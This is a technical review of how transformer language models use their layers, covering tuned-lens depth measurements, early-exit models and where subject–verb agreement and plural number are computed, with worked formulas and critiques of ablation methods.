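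The first effect was common and the second was rare. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, removing the features from layer 10 raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Removing random features changed either by only about 0.02. Removing the selected features therefore clearly affected the predictions, but it affected "the keys are" and "the keys is" almost equally. Across all six models and 13 kinds of grammar, only one kind, in GPT-2, met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria at a single layer. They suggest that the autoencoders or their selection method may have missed the relevant features, or that these features are spread over several layers. Removing features from several layers together would test the last possibility.

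## How many layers different tokens need

Removing a layer shows what a model can't do without it. Researchers can also leave the model intact and track how its prediction changes from layer to layer. If "the" is the top prediction by layer 5 whenever the model ends up predicting it, while "cabinet" becomes the top prediction only at layer 20, the two words seem to need different numbers of layers.

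### Reading a prediction after every layer

The logit lens often fails low in the stack, where the states are not yet in the form that the unembedding matrix takes as input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens, which that paper introduced, first converts the state with a linear map trained separately for each layer:

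$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, Norm is the model's final normalisation step, and $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the trained matrix and constant vector. If $A_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula gives the logit lens. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p_L$. It measures the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match:

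$$D(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_w p_L(w)\,\log\frac{p_L(w)}{p_\ell(w)}$$

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and had each model predict the next word, using 100,000 passages for each part of speech. They recorded the earliest layer at which the lens ranked the model's final prediction first.

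Determiners such as "the" first reached rank one around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The order was similar when measured by the last time a word moved into rank one instead of the first.

Word frequency explains much of this. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the lens's top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions.

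These figures mean that about 15 of every 100 first-layer guesses are very frequent words that are still the prediction at the final layer. That is nearly half of the 33 or so such words the model finally predicts in the same 100 positions. A word like "the" can therefore get a low depth score simply because the lens outputs it nearly everywhere. A low score doesn't mean the model could stop early. If Pythia stopped after one layer, it would produce a very frequent word at three quarters of all positions, and four out of five of those words would differ from its normal prediction.

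An average depth can also hide a wide spread. *Darkness Visible* (2026) recorded the layer of a 12-layer model at which the tuned lens first picked the token that actually came next. This happened by the end of the first layer for about 10% of tokens, at each of the next four layers for about 1% more, and over the remaining seven for another 32%. If determiners behave like this, an average of layer 5 could combine many that are the top prediction from the first layer with others that need most of the layers.

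The result also depends on what counts as settled. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares each layer's whole distribution with the final layer's and counts a token as settled only when they are close enough. If "the" is the top prediction at layer 5 with a probability of 20% and ends at 90%, it settles early by Gupta and colleagues' measure but possibly very late by this one.

### Does the lens favour frequent words?

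The early guesses could come from the lens rather than the model. The KL divergence weights each word by its probability, so frequent words have the most influence on the lens's training. If the state after layer 1 contained nothing useful about the next token, the lens could do no better than output the average of the model's final predictions every time, with words like "the" at the top. The constant $b_\ell$ alone could produce this output.

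Gupta and colleagues tested this by cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retraining the lens. If the lens had merely learned word frequencies, it should then have stopped favouring "the", but "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. They also trained the lens in the same way for every layer, yet frequent words dominate the predictions only in early layers. This is good evidence that the early states themselves favour "the", although the retraining test covers only one word.

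It is less clear that the model is making a guess at that point. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) argues that the plain logit lens is too weak to find many intermediate predictions, while a tuned lens may be strong enough to find predictions that aren't there. The two lenses give different results in early layers. With the logit lens, most of the top guesses in Gupta and colleagues' models were rare tokens.

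The researchers tested one of the tuned lens's findings with an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. According to the tuned lens, a model answering multiple-choice questions first moves the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) to the top of its ranking, then chooses between them in later layers. The researchers took the state at the last token of a different task, labelling a text "positive" or "negative", and patched it into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The layer where this changed matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B. The experiment supports the lens for that task, but the lens is still the only evidence for the ranking of parts of speech.

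### Models that can stop early

If some tokens need less depth, a model that can stop early should stop sooner on them. In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained translation models that could output a word after any of their six decoder layers. On German-to-English translation, one of them nearly matched the quality of a standard six-layer model while using an average of 1.42 layers per word. The models tended to stop earlier on words they predicted with more confidence.

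When translating "passengers shouldn't expect changes" into French, the model used more layers even for the common article "les" ("the"). Elbayad and colleagues attributed this to the missing article in the English. The number of layers here depended on how hard the word was to predict in that sentence, and its part of speech was only a rough guide.

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) studies a model that runs the same block of four layers repeatedly, with two ordinary layers before the block and two after it. During training, the number of loops varied at random around a mean of eight. After training, Logan added a stopping rule that freezes a token once the KL divergence between the model's predictions after successive loops falls below a threshold.

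With this rule, the model matched the quality of eight loops while using an average of 4.94. Logan trained this model on educational web pages. The table gives its mean number of loops for four types of token, and the order of the same types in a smaller model trained on simple children's stories.

| Token type | Mean loops, web-page model | Order in story model |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces | 3.58 | 1 (fewest loops) |
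| Numerals | 3.81 | 4 (most loops) |
| Punctuation | 4.16 | 2 |
| Words | 4.25 | 3 |

Spaces stopped first in both models, but numerals stopped last in the story model and second in the web model. Logan attributes this difference to the text, because the stories contain simple arithmetic that benefits from extra computation, whereas a number on a web page is often an isolated fact that more loops can't help to predict. That may be right, but the models also differed in size and in their average number of training loops. The order stayed the same with four times as much test text, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this result doesn't show whether the text or the other differences between the models were responsible.

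The differences are also small and come from a single training run. Words needed only 0.67 more loops than spaces and 0.09 more than punctuation. The absolute numbers depend on the threshold, because a stricter one makes every token run longer. The experiment measures how much computation each token gets, but it can't show whether particular layers specialise in certain tokens, because every loop uses the same weights.

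### Linking single tokens to attention heads

To find out which components matter for a token, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured what they call susceptibilities. They make many small random changes to the weights of one attention head, mostly changes that keep the model's loss low, and leave the other weights alone. For each altered copy of the model they record the average loss $L$ over ordinary text and the loss $\ell_{(x,y)}$ on one token $y$ after the context $x$. If $L^*$ is the average loss of the unaltered model, the susceptibility of head $C$ for that token is

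$$\chi^{C}_{(x,y)} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(L - L^*,\ \ell_{(x,y)} - L\right)$$

Suppose that three altered copies raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2 units, and raise the loss on "cats" by 0, 3 and 6. Altering the head then raises the loss on "cats" more than the average loss, and the susceptibility is −1.33. If the loss on "cats" instead changed by 0, −1 and −2, the susceptibility would be +1.33. Baker and colleagues compare each token's susceptibility with the head's average. They take a value below that average as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a value above it as a sign that the head hinders the prediction.

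They applied this to a model with three million parameters, two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. One pattern accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated tokens that start a word from tokens that end one, and it was almost the same for every head.

A much weaker pattern, which accounted for 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, contrasted word endings with sequences that repeat from earlier in the text. It also separated the five heads that earlier work had linked to copying repeated sequences from the other eleven. Both groups include heads from both layers, so the method distinguishes word endings by head and not by depth. The same division appeared in all four training runs examined. A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), used susceptibilities to map tokens and found similar tokens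 in the same areas of the map in all four runs.

A "word ending" here is any piece of text that finishes a word, so the "s" of "axolotls" counts in the same way as the "oth" of "sloth", and plurals have no category of their own. A two-layer model also has little room for differences in depth, and this one has no MLPs, which seem to matter most for inflection in larger models. The method could still help to study plurals in a deeper model by comparing the susceptibilities of "cats" and "cat" in matched sentences. This would take a lot of compute, because each component needs its own set of altered copies.

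### Number or choice of word

None of these studies compares singular with plural nouns. Gupta and colleagues put "cat" and "cats" in one category, and Logan puts all words in a single category. If "cats" becomes the model's top prediction only at layer 20, much earlier layers may have determined that the next noun is plural, and later layers may have determined that it is "cats" rather than "dogs".

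Results for other words don't settle the matter, because they point in opposite directions. In the multiple-choice task, the model finds the right kind of answer before the answer itself, which would correspond to choosing "plural noun" before "cats". In GPT-2 Medium, the present form of a verb rose first and the past form overtook it later, which would correspond to "cat" before "cats". Determiners aren't all early either. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a forecast of the next word that appears in late layers, as Kim and Lee (2026) found in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*

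When Pythia-6.9B gave a factual answer three tokens long, the tokens first became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, so each was easier to predict once the previous one was in place. If the tokeniser splits a plural, the final "s" might likewise be predicted at an earlier layer than the stem. Words split into more tokens also take more layers to read. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), patching the state at a word's last token recovered 80% of the effect of its first token by layer 2 for two-token words, but only by layer 6 for six-token words.

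For plurals that are single tokens, one could separate number from word choice by tracking two differences through the stack. After "The lion and the tiger are both big", the next word should be "cats". If $z_\ell(w)$ is the score a lens gives word $w$ after layer $\ell$, before softmax, the differences are

$$N_\ell = z_\ell(\text{cats}) - z_\ell(\text{cat}), \qquad W_\ell = z_\ell(\text{cat}) - z_\ell(\text{dog})$$

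$N_\ell$ measures the preference for the plural and $W_\ell$ the preference for cats over dogs. Other words in the vocabulary affect neither. The table shows two invented 32-layer models in which "dogs" leads "dog" by the same margin as "cats" leads "cat".

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, $N$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model A, $W$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Model A, leading word | dogs | dogs | dogs | cats |
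| Model B, $N$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Model B, $W$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B, leading word | cat | cat | cat | cats |

"Cats" becomes the top prediction at the same layer in both models, so Gupta and colleagues' measure would give them the same depth. But by layer 8, model A has settled on the plural and not yet on the meaning, while the reverse is true of model B.

The raw differences would partly reflect how common each word is. To correct for this, one could subtract the value of $N_\ell$ after a singular prompt such as "The tiger is a big". The lens adds the same constant $b_\ell$ for both prompts, so most of any built-in preference for frequent words would cancel. For $W_\ell$, one could subtract the value after a prompt about wolves and jackals, which should lead to "dogs".

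Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, made a similar separation for puzzles about family relationships. They measured the total probability each layer gave to 14 family words, and separately whether the right word was more probable than the other 13. They used the plain logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state already was to a readable answer, not what it would become after further processing. Using both lenses on plurals would show whether the order of $N$ and $W$ depends on the choice of lens.

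In some of the larger models tested, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. This suggests a check for plurals. If a harder clue to the animal delays $W$ but not $N$, the two are separate.

The wording of the prompts matters too, because "cat" can be correct, as in "The lion and the tiger are both big cat species." *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which tracked the preference for correct inflections during training, dealt with this by scoring each form together with a closing token, such as a full stop. A lens reads the prediction for one token at a time, so here it would be simpler to run the intact model first and discard prompts where it often continues "cat" with another noun.

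A lens can show that a state favours the plural, but not that the model uses that information, a limitation *PatchLens* (2026) notes for the logit lens. The last step would be to patch the state at the final word of the lion-and-tiger prompt into the tiger prompt, one layer at a time, and measure the model's output. Both prompts are about cats, so the patch should change the number but not the animal. The lowest layer at which the patch makes the model output "cats" is the first at which that position holds enough information about the plural. Patching from the wolf-and-jackal prompt into the lion-and-tiger prompt would locate the choice of animal in the same way.

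## Why the work would gather in some layers

In Pythia-1B, head 7 of layer 13 carries most of the information about the subject's number to the verb. Nobody has established why that head is in layer 13 and not, say, layer 4. Several explanations for this kind of concentration are possible, and more than one may be right.

### What has to come first

A head can copy from "keys" only what the embedding and earlier layers have put there. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) follows this rule, counting one head as passing information to another only if the first is in an earlier layer. The model computes the verb's score from the final state at "cabinet". Whatever marks "keys" as plural must therefore act before the head that copies the grammatical number to "cabinet", and any separate component that uses the number to favour "are" must act after that head.

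This predicts that disturbing the noun matters in lower layers and disturbing the prediction position matters in higher ones, as researchers found in BERT. It doesn't predict exactly which layers are involved. Pythia's heads and MLPs run in parallel within each layer, so three components that depend on one another must be in three different layers, and there are 560 ways to choose three layers out of 16.

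The order doesn't require three layers. If the embedding marks "keys" as plural and a head's output directly raises the score of "are", one layer is enough. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that a solution for a two-layer transformer also works in a deeper one whose higher layers pass the state along unchanged. In a residual stream, a layer does this by adding zero.

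The required order of the jobs could still make an average over many models look like a series of stages, even if no layer were special. Suppose training picked three of 16 layers at random and gave them the three jobs in that order. Counting layers from 1, recognising would on average happen at layer 4.25, carrying at 8.5 and choosing at 12.75.

However, the heads that carry number are in higher layers than this predicts. In all ten runs of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the leading head ended up in the top eight layers. Random placement would put the carrying step there about a quarter of the time, so the chance of that in all ten runs is about one in a million. Something other than order must cause this step to occur in higher layers.

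### Number that is already in the embedding

Models may need little computation to recognise common plurals because the embeddings of words like "keys" already mark them as plural. In that case, early layers should do more computation for plurals that the tokeniser splits, and for words like "sheep", whose number depends on context.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested how much an embedding can supply by itself. They added two new tokens, a singular and a plural noun for an invented creature, to two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text. The tokens had no spelling, so the models couldn't use a final "s" as a clue. They trained only the two new embeddings, on 15 examples each. In one version, the captions were the same for both words, and only the number of creatures in the picture showed which was plural.

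The models then chose the right verb for the new nouns more often than chance, even with three other nouns between subject and verb, though less often than for real nouns. During training, the new nouns' embeddings had moved along the direction that separates real singular nouns from real plural ones, each towards the correct side. Before adding the words, the researchers had used real nouns to find ways of changing number inside the model, and these worked on the new nouns too. Everything above the embeddings was frozen, so the models' existing agreement mechanism must have been able to use the number information in the new embeddings.

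Indirect evidence suggests that models need extra layers to process words split into several tokens. In patching experiments, models needed more layers to combine six tokens into a word than to combine two, and early layers helped Llama to recognise plurals split into several tokens. Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of regular nouns with words like "sheep". In "these sheep", an attention head has to carry the plural information from "these" to "sheep", so a probe at "sheep" should detect it only after at least one layer of attention, whereas a probe at "dogs" should detect it from the embedding onwards.

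Availability can't be the whole explanation, even for nouns. The subjects used to find the Pythia-1B circuit were all single tokens with regular plurals, yet the circuit includes plural-detecting neurons as late as layer 12. If the embedding were enough to establish number, those neurons would be redundant. Availability also explains little about the layers that carry number or determine the verb, because in "the keys to the cabinet", the embedding of "cabinet" contains no information about "keys".

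### What different training runs have in common

If training favours particular layers for grammar, models that start from different random weights should end up using the same ones. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, compared three versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and three of Pythia-160M. The versions of each model differed in their random seed.

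They used the sentence pairs in BLiMP. At each layer, they averaged a sentence's vectors over all its tokens and subtracted the average for the ungrammatical version from that for the grammatical one. Their sensitivity index measures whether these differences point in a consistent direction for each kind of grammar:

$$\mathrm{SSI}_\ell = \mathrm{Intra}_\ell - \mathrm{Inter}_\ell$$

$\mathrm{Intra}_\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between differences from the same kind of grammar, such as subject–verb agreement, and $\mathrm{Inter}_\ell$ is the average similarity to differences from other kinds. If these were 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the index would be 0.2.

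The layer profiles of the GPT-2 copies were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. But the most sensitive neurons in two GPT-2 copies overlapped by only 1.49%. Duan and colleagues conclude that training leads to the same layers but different neurons.

The low overlap between the sets of selected neurons isn't surprising, because neurons within a layer start out interchangeable, as heads do. Duan and colleagues typically selected about 5% of the neurons, and two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their members.

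The agreement between layers is more informative, but profiles with a correlation of 0.98 can still peak in different layers. Suppose one 12-layer profile rises steadily from 1 to 12, and another has the same values except that its last three are 12, 10 and 11. Their peaks are two layers apart, yet their correlation is 0.98. The reported profiles also average over many kinds of grammar, which peaked at different depths, with determiner–noun agreement strongest in upper layers and ellipsis in lower ones.

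These results could be consistent with those from Pythia-410M, even though the leading agreement head there was anywhere from layer 16 to layer 23, because a whole-sentence average could easily stay the same when one head takes over from another. The two studies also cover different stages of training. Duan and colleagues followed their models for about two billion tokens, which Pythia reaches at around step 1,000. Yao and colleagues report that at step 512 their Pythia models still preferred singular verbs after every subject. The main route in Pythia-1B moved from layer 15 to layer 13 only after step 2,000.

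Duan and colleagues also describe a critical period, in which the GPT-2 copies diverge early and then converge after about 16 million tokens. Their statistical test doesn't fit this well, since it gives a larger divergence in the late phase (0.19) than in the early one (−0.02). Training seems to make a broad region of the stack more likely to handle a given kind of grammar, while the exact layer of an important head depends partly on chance.

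It is less clear why training would make a circuit more concentrated. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first agreement circuit forms by chance from useful features, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. The smaller circuit did no better on the test, though. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, when its errors came from sentences with a misleading second noun. Any benefit was probably elsewhere, perhaps in freeing neurons for other predictions. Duan and colleagues found sharper peaks in larger Pythia models, whereas one might expect small models to concentrate grammar most if saving space were the main reason.

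### One vector with two jobs

The transformer's design gives another reason for some work to happen in late layers. At "cabinet", the stream must store information that later words may need and also turn into a prediction of "are". *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that these jobs interfere when one vector does both.

If so, a model should form the prediction only near the top. Other positions can read what a layer writes at "cabinet" only through the attention heads of a later layer. No layer follows the last one, so its output affects only the next-word prediction, and it can replace stored information with a prediction without removing anything later positions could use.

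Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, built models with two stacks of layers, one for storing context and one for predicting. Kim trained probes to identify the previous token from each layer. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss jumped from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so most of the decline in stored information came in the last two layers. In a model with two 12-layer stacks, the storing stack still had a probe loss of 2.03 at its top layer. In the predicting stack, the loss rose gradually, from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

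The abrupt change near the top therefore seems to come from using a single stream. Separating the jobs also improved predictions. In Kim's best design, every predicting layer reads the final state of the storing stack. This design beat ordinary transformers with the same amount of computation at all four sizes tested. It lost more than a third of its advantage when the predicting stack continued the storing stack's stream instead of starting a new one.

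This would explain why the neurons that determine whether the model outputs "is" or "are" lie close to the top in Pythia-1B and Llama. It doesn't explain where a model detects plural nouns, and Kim did not test grammatical number. The change may also preserve number better than a word's identity, since probes can read a noun's inflection accurately through to the top layers.

*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a model that separates information differently, keeping the original token embeddings in one stream that no layer can alter while every layer writes to another. Kerce and Fox looked for heads that attend from a pronoun to the noun it refers to, using 29 cases, some of which depended on whether the noun was singular or plural. The five best heads were all in layers 3 and 4 of the six-layer model, counting from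 0, whereas a standard model's best heads were in layers 1 and 3. A model's design can apparently change where such heads form. But Kerce and Fox trained only one model of each design, and the Pythia results show how much a head's location can vary between runs of the same design.

### Scoring every layer during training

Normally, training scores only the final prediction, so lower layers have no direct reason to produce a readable answer. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, added a score for every layer. In a six-layer model, the training loss becomes

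$$L = L_5 + 0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\frac{\ell+1}{6}\,L_\ell$$

Here $L_\ell$ is the loss for the prediction taken after layer $\ell$. The final layer's loss still has the most weight. The loss at layer 4 counts for about 8% as much, and the loss at layer 0 for less than 2%. A control model had the same design but was trained only on the loss at its final layer.

This small change moved predictions to lower layers. With the extra scores, 26% of predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. Late processing may therefore result partly from scoring only the last layer.

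Kerce also argues that the extra scores reduce redundancy. If every layer itself has to improve the prediction, removing a head should do more damage. The table shows how removing two heads from the last layer changed the probability of the correct answer. Kerce removed a different pair for gender than for the other tasks.

| Task | Test cases | Every layer scored | Final layer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
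| Capital letters | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Gender of a pronoun | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Pronouns that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

The effects are 5 to 23 times as large when every layer is scored, but the evidence is weak. The factor of 23 compares two averages whose 95% confidence intervals both include zero. A chart in the same paper shows much smaller effects for capital letters, −2.7% and −0.7%. Kerce also removed the same numbered heads from both models. If the control model does this work in other heads, removing these heads would have little effect even without redundancy. None of the tasks tests plurals, so agreement might stay where it is.

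### Peaks that come from the method

Redundancy can create a false peak by making layers that share a job look unimportant. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports an example from small transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten runs, removing them individually did no harm on average, while removing them all reduced accuracy from 73% to zero. These components were most common in layer 1, so single removals would have greatly understated that layer's importance.

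Backup components can also be hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removed a model's main heads for a task and then looked for heads that had become more important. This ranked known backup heads above other heads about 94% of the time. When it instead removed other sets of heads, with similar damage to the model, the figure was 40%, which is no better than guessing. The backups were therefore specific to the heads they replaced. To find all the routes for grammatical number in Pythia-1B, one would have to remove the layer-13 head and repeat the search.

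Different ways of removing attention can give different results for which layer matters most. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied how a model uses a name in its input as a shortcut. Blocking attention to the name in one layer at a time had the largest effect in layer 16. Removing heads individually and adding up their effects ranked layer 15 first, while removing all the heads in a layer at once ranked layer 12 first. No single layer matched the effect of blocking a window of four layers. The task wasn't grammatical, but researchers use the same methods to study agreement.

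Selecting the top components can also make a circuit look too small. Suppose 20 neurons each contribute 2.5% of an effect and another 5,000 each contribute 0.01%, so that each group accounts for half. A researcher who counts the neurons needed to reach 50%, as Yao and colleagues did, would report 20, even though the other half of the effect is spread across 5,000 neurons.

Some components may also be selected because they score well by luck. Yao and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their circuit on sentence pairs other than the 400 they used to choose it. Altering the neurons outside the circuit hardly affected the choice of verb, so its small size isn't just a result of the cutoff they chose. But another small circuit might have worked as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments on tiny networks in which researchers checked every possible circuit and found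 many that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The number grew quickly with the size of the network.

### Number that many layers write

Many layers may each add to the plural, so it may be a mistake to look for a single layer that produces it. Yao and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control grammatical number at each depth they tested in Pythia-1B, but that direction seemed to change from layer to layer. They attribute the change to MLPs writing additional number information into the residual stream. Solinsky and Pakhomov similarly found that more features activate on plural nouns in Pythia-70M than the model uses to choose the verb.

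One possible reason layers write the plural mark repeatedly is that the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, and layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it. A plural mark of size 2 in a stream of length 10 has a strength of 0.2 after rescaling. If the stream has grown to length 40 by layer 12, the same mark has a strength of only 0.05. Later layers would have to add about 6 to the mark's size to restore its strength to 0.2.

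Repeated writing would explain why probes can read number at every depth, and why removing one layer often has little effect on agreement. It also fits the plural detectors in Pythia-1B, which are spread unevenly over seven layers. But repeated writing at the noun doesn't explain the carrying step, which depends mainly on one head.
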